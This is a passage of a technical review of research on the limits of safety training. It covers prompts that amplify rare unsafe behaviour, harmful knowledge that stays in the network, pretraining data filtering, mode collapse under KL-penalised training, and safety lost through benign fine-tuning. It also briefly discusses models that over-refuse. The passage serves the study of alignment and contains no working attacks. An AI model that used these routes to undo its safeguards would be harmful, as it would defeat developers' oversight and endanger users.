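Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, ask whether safety training and filters can bring the rate of harmful answers to zero. The goal they set, the ideal eliminator, has the same formula as the conditioned model. They call a training method support-preserving if every answer possible before training is still possible afterwards. Tilting has this property at any positive β.

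The first theorem is that if the base model gives harmful answers with positive probability, and training multiplies the probability of almost every harmful answer by a positive factor, then the trained model also gives harmful answers with positive probability. The proof takes one line, because a sum of positive terms is positive. The assumption is close to the conclusion, and the theorem doesn't limit how small the remaining probability can be.

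Without such a limit, positive support alone tells us little about whether a model has a dangerous capability. A network with random weights also gives every text a positive probability. If it chose evenly among 100,000 tokens, it would write a particular set of 200-token instructions with probability 10^−1000, which nobody would call a dangerous capability. A tilted model with A = 0.1 and β = 0.01 would give an unsafe answer about three times in 10^43, which is too rare to distinguish from zero by sampling.

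Dutt and colleagues therefore need a further argument about filters that may query the model only q times per prompt. They state that any such filter lets some harm through, which is false as worded, because a filter that returns the same refusal to every prompt makes no queries and passes nothing harmful. The claim makes sense if the filter has to return one of the model's own answers, because even a perfect filter then fails when all q answers are harmful.

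Two more theorems cover imperfect filters. One uses a standard cryptographic assumption to construct models whose harmful answers no efficient filter can recognise, because recognising them requires a secret key. This is a worst case, and it doesn't show that ordinary harmful answers are as hard to recognise. The other theorem gives a lower bound of order d/m on the remaining harm, where m is the number of statistical queries and d measures the complexity of the possible harmful sets. This bound shrinks to zero as m grows, so it guarantees some remaining harm only for a fixed number of queries. The paper gives proof sketches for these results, and the sketch for the statistical bound inverts the ratio to m/d.

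In the experiments, several filters chose among answers from existing models, with budgets of 1, 4, 16 and 64 queries per prompt. The prompts were about cybersecurity or came from a public collection of unsafe prompts. The table shows the share of answers labelled harmful for the filter that usually worked best. This filter sampled several answers and returned the one with the lowest keyword-based risk score.

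| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Nemotron-Super, 70 billion | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Dutt and colleagues read these figures as a "harm floor". The smallest model's rate does level off, but the largest model's rate fell by about 29% with each quadrupling of the budget up to 16, and by 25% with the next. That looks more like a slow, steady decline than a floor, though larger budgets would be needed to tell.

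Support preservation doesn't explain the levelling-off either. If every prompt had a 42% chance of a harmful answer, 16 independent draws would all be harmful about once in a million times, so a perfect filter would almost always return a safe answer. The filtered answers were harmful 28% of the time. Either the filter selected harmful answers when safe ones were available, or the model produced almost only harmful answers to some prompts.

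The study's main weakness is its measure of harm. It used a keyword rule to detect signs of compliance, such as step-by-step instructions or terms associated with software exploits, and signs of refusal. A sound explanation of how to defend a website could contain the same words as an attack. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use human labels and that the rates aren't definitive lower bounds. The results are reasonable evidence that simple keyword filters leave many answers of this kind, but we can learn little from them about the limits of safety training.

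### Prompts that raise a small probability

A tiny probability of unsafe behaviour matters more if a prompt can multiply it. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) studies whether one can. Its framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good) for a given kind of behaviour. It treats the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved part with weight w and a well-behaved part with weight 1−w.

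As text accumulates, Bayes' rule changes the weights, as it did for the careful and careless characters in the earlier example. Suppose that each sentence typical of the ill-behaved part adds at least g to the log odds on average, where g is a lower bound on the KL divergence between the two parts per sentence. The main theorem then states that some prompt of about

(1/g) × (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

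sentences brings the model's expected score to within ε of the worst behaviour that the framework assumes, or below it. The theorem holds for every w above zero.

The weight enters the formula only through its logarithm, so making bad behaviour much rarer gives little protection. From experiments on the LLaMA family, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for log(1/w) and 5 to 20 for g. At the lower end of both ranges, the ill-behaved part has a weight of one in 66 million, and the formula gives 4.3 sentences for ε = 0.1. Either cutting the weight by another factor of 1,000 or choosing the best of 1,000 sampled answers adds only 1.4 sentences.

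They also found that g was about five times larger for a chat model trained with RLHF than for a model that had only been pretrained. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. If so, the two effects partly cancel. With g five times larger, the required prompt gets longer only if log(1/w) grows more than about fivefold.

How much this proves depends on the assumptions. One can always write a distribution over text as a mixture, for example by sorting the training text by source. But the theorem also requires the ill-behaved part to stay ill-behaved after every possible prompt, which is much harder to guarantee. A character who is rude only to people who are rude first would not meet this requirement. The two parts must also remain distinguishable however long the text gets, though Wolf and colleagues show that if the difference shrinks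 slowly, a result still holds with longer prompts.

They also couldn't extract the two parts from a real model, so they used a chat model and a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as stand-ins. The chat model's behaviour worsened after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. The model dated from 2023, and the behaviours were attitudes, such as disagreeableness, that require no expertise. Their score also applies only to the next sentence, so it doesn't measure whether a model can give long, accurate instructions for something dangerous.

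The theorem doesn't apply to a model that is exactly conditioned on every prompt. Such a model stays safe after any text for which a safe answer is possible. A tilted model is more vulnerable because its safety depends on A, the base model's probability of a safe answer. At λ = 9.1, most of the tilted model's answers are unsafe on any prompt for which A is below about one in 9,000. A fixed β can't protect against prompts that make A arbitrarily small.

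In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) avoid the mixture by splitting each prompt into a concept, which fixes the information requested, and a query, which is the wording around it. They assume that the concept alone determines which explanations are possible. They also assume that safety training does not eliminate harmful explanations, so their analysis is not evidence for this claim.

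Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested more directly whether training changes what a model knows or only what it expects. They measured how the probability of a behaviour rises as a prompt contains more examples of it, and fitted a curve derived from Bayes' rule. In the simplest version, the model considers two tasks with prior weights ρ and ρ′, which give the next example probabilities p and p′. After n examples, the next one has probability

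(ρ p^(n+1) + ρ′ p′^(n+1)) / (ρ p^n + ρ′ p′^n).

If p is larger than p′, this approaches p as n grows, for any nonzero prior ρ. Suppose p is 0.8 and p′ is 0.2, so each example multiplies the odds by 4. Reducing ρ from 10% to 0.01% then delays the rise by only about five examples. Training that lowered p instead would lower the value the curve approaches.

Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the tuned model had lower priors on harmful behaviours. With enough examples, however, the fitted weight of those behaviours approached 1 in both models. They conclude that instruction tuning changed the model's prior but not its knowledge.

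We would expect this if safety training resembles tilting, but the evidence is indirect. The prior is a fitted parameter rather than an observed quantity, and curves with no Bayesian interpretation fitted about as well. Across seven instruction-tuned models, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian curve and 0.160 for a logistic one. In small models trained on artificial data, direct preference optimisation did more than change the prior. It lowered the probabilities that the models gave to typical examples of every task, including the one it was supposed to favour. Arora and colleagues therefore do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

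### What remains inside the network

Researchers have also looked for retained capabilities inside the network. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an early argument by Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over existing capabilities. The wrapper makes the capabilities look changed, but a little further training can bring them back. Arora and colleagues cite eleven studies from 2023 and 2024 in which post-training changed behaviour only superficially.

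*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan et al., 2026) compared models that refuse equally well but have different histories. One copy of a Qwen1.5 model received safety training on 1,000 examples. Another copy learned from 1,000 harmful answers before receiving the same safety training. After training, both copies gave almost no harmful answers on HarmBench.

To see what the models represented while refusing, Yang and colleagues translated the internal activity at each layer into its 20 highest-scoring words. An automated judge, without being told which model each word came from, marked the words that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. Human checkers confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms. In one case, "phishing" could be read from the internal activity of a model that was refusing a request for a deceptive message.

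The copies with earlier harmful training generally had more such words at all three model sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The differences were small, with the largest average gap, in the 4-billion-parameter model, at 0.106 words, or about one extra word for every nine lists of 20. The gap reached 0.255 near the middle of that network. It was close to zero in the first layer of every model, so it doesn't simply reflect the words in the prompt.

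These results support the claim that similar behaviour can hide different internal states. They are weaker evidence that safety training leaves dangerous capabilities in place. A model may represent "phishing" because it has recognised what it should refuse, and finding that word in its internal states doesn't show that it has a working plan. Yang and colleagues tried to separate recognition from harmful content by sorting the words into these roles, but a single word often fits either one. The study also compares two training histories, not the same model before and after safety training, so it doesn't measure the amount of dangerous capability that safety training removed.

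Safety behaviour can also remain in a network after further training suppresses it. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) concerns models such as R1, which respond less safely to harmful prompts after training for reasoning. Removing the neurons responsible for reasoning makes these models safer without adding any weights, so the safety mechanism must still have been present but inactive. Together with the evidence on harmful knowledge, this suggests that fine-tuning tends to suppress earlier behaviour, good or bad, more readily than it erases it.

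### Removing the knowledge instead

If conditioning the answers leaves the knowledge in place, a developer can try to keep the model from acquiring it. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by filtering the pretraining data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on all the data, and the others on versions with documents related to biological threats removed.

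The filter first flagged any document that contained at least two keywords from a list, and a small classifier then judged whether the document was about the dangerous subject. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% there. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

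Filtering documents is a kind of conditioning, because a perfect predictor of the filtered data would be the original distribution over documents, conditioned on a document passing the filter. The strict filter passed 91.58% of the main pretraining documents, so the divergence is −log 0.9158, or 0.09 nats per document. Conditioning the answers to a single prompt with A = 0.1 gives a divergence of 2.30 nats, yet it need not remove any knowledge. The size of a divergence is therefore a poor guide to lost capability. It matters more whether the network ever trained on the few documents that contain the knowledge.

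O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that stands in for more dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, against 25% for guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

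It was also hard to teach the filtered models the missing material. Filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about the subject, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after pretraining.

Those safeguards included unlearning methods, which try to remove or suppress knowledge that a model already has. One of them, circuit breaking, trains a small set of added weights to redirect the network's internal activity on harmful text but leave it unchanged on harmless text. It matched filtering in the initial tests and did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions. But its effect quickly disappeared when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary encyclopaedia text, while the effect of filtering lasted. That text is unlikely to have taught the models the missing biology, so circuit breaking had probably hidden the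 knowledge without removing it.

When a prompt included a passage containing the answer, models trained on filtered data used it about as readily as the unfiltered model did. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, so combining it with filtering covered more cases than either did alone. No combination of safeguards held up when a model had both been trained further on the subject and been given the relevant passage in its prompt. This weakness matters more for models that can search the web, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model.

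The researchers also tried replacing dangerous knowledge with false information by adding rewritten scientific documents to the final phase of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject. They suspect the documents made the models better at guessing answers to biology questions, and that the false claims were too disconnected to form a coherent set of beliefs.

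Filtering appears to work for knowledge but not for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other groups who filtered toxic or generally harmful text from pretraining data. After safety fine-tuning, the filtered models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. Those groups suggested that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues propose that this explanation applies to tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, which don't depend on precise facts. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing them can make a large difference.

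On this hypothesis, data filtering can make a model's harmful answers inaccurate, but the model may still attempt them. Safety fine-tuning can make those attempts rare, but the knowledge stays in the network. A safety test that counts every attempt as unsafe, even if it is inaccurate, would therefore not measure the benefit of filtering, and a test of factual knowledge would not measure the benefit of fine-tuning.

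It is unclear how far the results extend to stronger systems. The models in the study were small and had no instruction tuning, and their training ended once the unfiltered version reached about 50% on the original biology test. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology the filter left in. Multiple-choice questions also can't test whether a model could guide someone through a long practical task, which is the capability developers worry about most.

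## Loss of variety in the model's answers

Conditioning a base model on safety should preserve the variety of its safe answers, just as it preserves the model's capabilities. Many fine-tuned models instead show mode collapse, which means they concentrate on a few answers or kinds of answer. This lack of variety counts against the conditioning account only if the base model's safe answers were more varied.

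### How much variety conditioning should remove

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the collision probability, which is the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. One divided by this probability is the effective number of answers, which equals K when K answers are equally likely. In the earlier five-answer example, the base model has 4.6 effective answers and the conditioned model has 2.8, close to the maximum of three. The model that is 98% safe but gives the third answer 88% of the time has 1.3 effective answers.

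Conditioning divides each safe answer's probability by A, the probability that the base model answers safely, so it can raise the collision probability by a factor of at most 1/A². If the base model is safe 99% of the time on an ordinary prompt, the effective number of answers can fall by no more than 2%. Conditioning can also increase variety. Suppose a base model gives the same harmful answer 90% of the time and ten harmless answers 1% of the time each. Conditioning raises the effective number of answers from about 1.2 to ten.

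Conditioning can greatly reduce variety on dangerous prompts. If 95% of the base model's safe answers are refusals and we count all refusals as one answer, the conditioned model has only about 1.1 effective answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with one of two stock phrases. This is evidence of mode collapse only if the base model's safe answers opened in more varied ways.

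### Measured losses

According to Skobelev and colleagues, an early study by Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both within and across prompts, but did not meaningfully change variety in instruction following.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through the training of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In the Instruct version, supervised fine-tuning removed 38% of the base model's variety, direct preference optimisation 23% and reinforcement learning 5%, which left 34%. In the Think version, which reasons before it answers, supervised fine-tuning alone removed 62%, and the final model kept 38%. Models trained with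 reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93%.

Most of the loss in Olmo 3 therefore came before reinforcement learning, in stages that train on other models' answers or on preference pairs. The 93% figure warrants some caution because most of the 15 tasks were unlike those the reward covered. On story writing, the models trained only by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of the base model's variety but wrote no better than it did.

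The training stage that reduces variety most differs between models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimisation reduced it. After preference optimisation, all sampled answers had essentially the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Karouzos and colleagues attribute such differences to the training data. The Think version learned from the reasoning of only two teacher models. The Instruct version started from the already narrowed Think model, drew on more sources and recovered some variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

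Supervised fine-tuning does not always reduce variety. Skobelev and colleagues started with four instruction-tuned models, three of which repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people answering the same survey questions. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought all four close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models began with more variety than human programmers, and fine-tuning reduced it towards the human level. These results fit the earlier point that supervised training makes a model answer more like whoever wrote the training answers.

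A trained model's answers may also vary less because fewer of them are wrong, and conditioning on correctness would have the same effect. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from other losses of variety by measuring variety among correct answers only. The base model's correct answers are in effect samples from the conditioned model, so if the trained model's correct answers vary less than these, training has departed from conditioning. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained when only correct answers were counted, compared with 38% on a set of short programming problems. These tests are approximate because the sampling settings favoured likely tokens.

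The loss may not show up in measures of wording. In the Think model's stories, the measured variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An automated judge still preferred its stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Better stories may have required some of this narrowing, but safety conditioning cannot explain it, because few of the base model's stories would have been unsafe.

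### A good target that training misses

Skobelev and colleagues prove that the collision probabilities of a model and its target differ by at most the square root of KL(target||model). The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which holds for either order of the arguments, so the same bound applies to the reverse KL, KL(model||target), which penalised training minimises. A model within 0.01 nats of its target can differ from it in collision probability by at most 0.1. So if penalised training produces a collapsed model, either the model is far from its target or the target has little variety.

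Dymetman argues that the fine-tuned model is far from its target. As β falls, the target for a yes/no reward approaches the conditioned model, which is as varied as the base model's acceptable answers. But if the network can't represent the target, training has to end at some other distribution, and the reverse KL influences which one.

The reverse KL is often called mode-seeking and the forward KL mass-covering. Suppose the target gives each of two good answers about half the time and a bad answer one time in a million. A model that always gives the first good answer has a reverse KL of 0.69 and an infinite forward KL. A model that gives each good answer 45% of the time and the bad one 10% of the time has a reverse KL of 1.06 and a forward KL of 0.11. Choosing between these two models by lowest KL would therefore select the repetitive one under the reverse KL and the one that makes mistakes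 under the forward KL.

Dymetman tested the argument on a problem small enough to compute exactly. Each sequence has three tokens, each of them 0, 1 or 2, and passes if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass, and the base model produces a passing sequence about 35% of the time. The model being trained picks its last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot compare the last token with the first.

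Dymetman measured variety by entropy, the average of −log q(y) over a model's answers, where q(y) is the probability the model gives to answer y. If K answers are equally likely, the entropy is log K. The base model's entropy is about 3.1, equivalent to 22 equally likely sequences, and the conditioned model's is about 2.0, equivalent to seven. Training with λ = 5 put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which gave an entropy of 1.10. At λ = 10, 97% was on 000 alone, and by λ = 100 the entropy had fallen to 0.04. The conditioned model gives a combined probability of about 49% to the six passing sequences that training nearly eliminated. Eight different base models showed the same pattern.

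Some of this loss is unavoidable. If the last token depends only on the middle one, a model that always passes can produce at most one sequence for each middle token, or three in total. Dymetman points out that the same restricted family contains a model much closer to the conditioned one, with a forward KL of about 1.0 instead of 6.3. However, that model passes only 39% of the time, hardly more than the base model, so it would have little use where passing means being safe.

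The fall from three sequences to one came instead from gradient ascent, which failed to find the best mixture of 000, 111 and 222. A model that copies its first token twice always passes, whatever mixture of these sequences it produces. The best mixture scores higher on the penalised objective than 000 alone because it is just as successful and closer to the base model.

Dymetman found the same kind of failure with a model that uses both earlier tokens and can represent the conditioned model exactly. At large λ, training still collapsed because the pressure to pass was so strong at the start that the model concentrated on a few common passing sequences before the penalty could restore the proportions. Starting from a solution found at a moderate λ greatly reduced the collapse. A developer might therefore do better to lower β gradually than to start with a very small one, though this experiment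 is far too small to settle that for language models.

### A target that is already narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the target is at fault. They observe that the labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" describe models too limited to match their target. If a model is flexible enough, minimising either divergence leads to the target itself, so what matters is the target's shape. For any two answers, it satisfies

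log[p(y)/p(y′)] = log[ref(y)/ref(y′)] + (r(y) − r(y′))/β.

When two answers have equal rewards, the second term is zero and the tuned model keeps the reference model's ratio between them at every β, so weakening the penalty doesn't make the rarer answer more likely relative to the other.

When the rewards differ, 1/β magnifies the gap. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.1 the higher-reward answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, it becomes more than 10^43 times as likely.

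β also determines when a better but rarer answer overtakes a common one. In one of their examples, the rewards are 0.75 and 1, and the lower-scoring answer is about 6.7 times as likely under the reference model. The two become equally likely when β is about 0.13. Above that value the common answer leads, and below it the better one does.

Dymetman, like GX-Chen and colleagues, derives the tilted model as the optimum, finds that equal rewards preserve the reference model's proportions, and expects trouble when β is small. Which explanation of the collapse applies depends largely on whether the judge gives a yes/no verdict or a graded score. With a yes/no verdict, the optimum keeps its variety as β falls, so a collapse must come from training that fails to reach it. With a graded score, the optimum itself narrows, so even perfect training would produce a collapsed model.

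They also disagree about what the target should be. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as varied only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, so the conditioned model falls short whenever the base model gives some of those answers much more probability than others. Dymetman considers the conditioned model the right target because it keeps the base model's proportions. If an answer is as rare among acceptable answers after training as it was before, that isn't mode collapse in the sense used here.

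An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues fits Dymetman's explanation at least as well as their own. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. All but one of the runs with ordinary penalised training ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model favoured. Because the rewards are equal, the target has the same ratio of 1s to 2s as the base model, so these runs missed the target unless that ratio was already extreme.

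The proposed remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), raises the reward of good answers that are rare under the reference model by just enough to make all good answers equally likely in the target distribution. With MARA, many runs on the 1-or-2 task gave both numbers about equally often. In a test on creative questions with Qwen3-1.7B, the average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.0 before training, 4.0 after GRPO, and 4.1 and 4.6 after two versions of MARA, with standard errors of about 0.25. The gain is modest, and GRPO had caused little loss on this measure.

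*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety to maximizing average reward, which a KL penalty can counteract but not remove. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, so that outcomes end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards.

In safety training, equalising good answers can make harms that the judge misses much more common. Conditioning can make such a harm at most 1/a(J) times as common as it is in the base model, but an exact MARA target has no such limit. If the judge wrongly passes an answer that the base model gives once in a billion times, the target makes it as likely as the most common safe answer. In practice, training can only reward answers that the model produces, which gives some protection.

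### Bias towards typical text

The judge may also prefer answers that the base model already finds likely. In *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), this "typicality bias" appears in the reward as an extra term:

r(y) = true quality + b · log ref(y).

Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer what is familiar and easy to process, so b is probably positive for human annotators. To estimate b, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. Annotators still gave higher helpfulness ratings to answers to which a base model assigned higher probability. The estimated b was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5.

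Putting this reward into the formula for the tilted model gives

ref(y)^γ · exp(true quality/β)/Z, with γ = 1 + b/β.

Among equally good answers, each answer's probability is therefore proportional to its probability under the reference model raised to a power γ greater than 1. With γ = 2, the shares of the three safe answers in the five-answer example would change from 20%, 44% and 36% to 11%, 53% and 36%. As γ grows, the most typical answer's share approaches 100%, even if the reward model has learned the annotators' preferences perfectly.

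The measured bias may have a weaker effect than the formula suggests, because the estimates of b use the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, correcting for this difference divides b by 100, which lowers γ from 6.7 to about 1.06 at β = 0.1. The bias could still matter when the penalty is weak, since γ would be 1.57 at β = 0.01.

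Typicality bias can't explain the loss of variety in mathematics, where a program checks the answers and doesn't favor familiar ones. It is a more plausible cause in preference training, including safety training in which people choose between two refusals. The wording that sounds most like a standard refusal would then become more likely relative to other wordings.

*Verbalized Sampling* also offers a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for several answers with their probabilities instead of one answer. In creative writing, this raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. The result suggests that training often makes other answers unlikely without removing the model's ability to produce them. It also casts doubt on Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes at the time of use cannot undo the collapse. They found that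 turning off the models' reasoning didn't restore variety, but they did not test prompts that ask for a set of answers.

### Aiming at the conditioned model directly

If the trouble lies in how training approaches a good target, another divergence might do better. Kruszewski and colleagues use the α-divergences, which run from the forward KL (as α goes to 0) to the reverse KL (as α goes to 1). They prove that the divergence of a model π from the conditioned model splits into two parts. If π gives a safe answer with probability μ, then

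D_α = (1 − μ^α)/(α(1−α)) + μ^α · D_α(π(·|S), a(·|S)).

The first part penalizes unsafe answers, and the second measures the error in the proportions among safe answers. As α approaches 1, this penalty grows without limit while the second part stays finite, so α sets the relative weight of the two kinds of error. The table shows the formula's values for the 93% safe and 98% safe models from the five-answer example.

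| Model | α near 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% safe, right proportions | 0.07 | 0.14 | 7.0 |
| 98% safe, mostly one answer | 0.91 | 0.76 | 2.6 |

A wrong answer gets a reward of −1, and a correct answer y gets (p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, where p is the conditioned model and π is the network being trained. With α = 0, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 if the network gives it half as often as it should, and a negative reward if the network gives it too often. With α close to 1, all correct answers get nearly the same reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The calculation requires A for each problem, and estimates from four sampled answers worked about as well as estimates from 128. Kruszewski and colleagues cap the reward at 10 because training is otherwise unstable at low α.

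They tested the method on proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The starting model was a 7-billion-parameter prover that its developers had already fine-tuned. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@256 is the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds. Both are averaged over 200 problems held out from training.

| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
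|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

Exact conditioning, or exact tilting, could not lower pass@256, because it never reduces the chance of success on any problem. GRPO without a penalty lowered it by 5.5 points, or 11 problems. Poor generalisation could account for part of the drop, since the test problems were new to the model. But the proofs also became more alike. The entropy of lemma choice fell from 4.1 to 2.6, compared with 3.9 for α = 0.25, and on one problem GRPO produced 16 identical proofs.

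The comparison supports using the conditioned model as a target, but it is only weak evidence that the new divergence is better than an ordinary penalty. On pass@256, α = 0.25 beat GRPO with β = 0.1 by three problems. Differences of a few points may be noise, since α = 0.96 appears to do well on both measures but α = 0.97 gave only 81.5% on pass@256. Dymetman cites separate work by L. Li and others (2025) in which replacing the reverse KL improved both measures.

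All of these models are still far from the conditioned model, which would succeed on the first attempt at every problem the starting model could ever solve. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising α gradually during training to test whether the divergence matters mainly because of the path training takes or because of what the network can represent, but they have not yet run that experiment.

### From mathematics to safety

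Most of the evidence for and against these explanations comes from mathematics and toy problems, and none of the experiments isolates safety training. The algebra applies to any yes/no safety verdict, and so does the risk of starting with a very small β. Strong pressure to be safe can lead a network to concentrate on whichever safe answers are already common, which on dangerous prompts are often refusals. Less variety in the wording of refusals does little harm, but users lose helpful answers when the model refuses prompts that the base model could have answered safely.

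The right balance between the two kinds of error is different in safety fine-tuning than in theorem proving. A theorem prover can accept many failures in exchange for variety because the checker rejects wrong proofs and each one wastes a single attempt, whereas an unsafe answer may reach a user. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their method follows the verdict less strictly, and that this would be more worrying in alignment than in theorem proving. A developer who had to release one of the two models in the five-answer example could reasonably choose the repetitive one that is 98% safe.

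If a reliable judge can also check answers before users see them, the model that is 93% safe becomes the better choice. Discarding its unsafe answers yields exactly the conditioned model and takes an average of 1.08 draws per answer. Filtering the other model also makes it completely safe, but it would still give the same answer about 90% of the time.

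## Return of harmful behaviour under further training

A filter on answers protects users only while the model and the filter remain unchanged. Many models are fine-tuned further after safety training, often by people who mean no harm and only want to adapt the model to a new task. Exact conditioning and tilting predict different results for this further training.

### How far the log-odds must fall

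No later Bayesian update can bring back the unsafe answers that exact conditioning removes, whereas tilting only makes them rarer. Write ℓ for the log-odds of a safe answer, log(μ/(1−μ)). The formula for the tilted model then gives

ℓ = log(A/(1−A)) + λ.

Lowering ℓ by λ, while keeping the proportions among safe answers and among unsafe answers fixed, restores the base model exactly. This changes one number per prompt, by the same amount for every prompt if safety training used the same β throughout. The model doesn't have to relearn how to write a harmful answer.

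The required change is also small. If tilting has raised a prompt's rate of safe answers from 10% to 99.9%, λ is 9.1, and about 13 independent pieces of evidence that each favour unsafe answers two to one would cancel the tilt. If training had made unsafe answers as rare as one in a trillion, about 43 would be enough. Easy recovery is therefore consistent with tilting and is evidence against exact conditioning, but we can infer little from it about how rare unsafe answers had become.

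A steady decline in log-odds would look like a sudden collapse to someone who measured only the share of unsafe answers. In this example, the share jumps from 1% to 50% as λ falls from 6.8 to 2.2. The collapse would also look uneven across prompts, because the share depends on A as well as λ.

### Safety loss from harmless data

Early evidence comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers. Training on Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, raised the share of answers with the worst rating from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Training on Dolly, another instruction dataset, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%, respectively.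 Some subjects, such as malware and fraud, were consistently more affected than others. The researchers suspected gaps in the safety data or biases in the pretraining data, but an equal shift in log-odds would also produce unequal increases if the subjects had different starting rates.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and copies of both with extra safety training. Before further training, the original models gave unsafe answers to 6.2% and 7.3% of harmful requests, and the copies gave none. The table shows the percentages after training on 100 harmless examples.

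| Model and harmless data | Original model | With 256 extra safety examples | With 10,000 extra safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Alpaca | 75.4 | 85.7 | 59.6 |
| Llama, Dolly | 66.9 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 63.6 | 72.4 | 67.5 |
| Qwen, Dolly | 73.6 | 79.6 | 67.8 |

The Llama results partly reflect general damage, since training on Alpaca also lowered those models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 14 to 16 percentage points. The Qwen models lost only three to five points, so their results are better evidence that safety is especially fragile.

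Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate back to zero, as one would expect if a small shift in log-odds separates the two states. Guo and colleagues also measured how strongly each layer of the network promoted words that begin a refusal and words that begin a compliant answer. After the harmless training, the signal for refusal still grew in the later layers, but the signal for compliance grew more. This fits the account well, because the difference between the two signals at the output is the log-odds of one word against the other.

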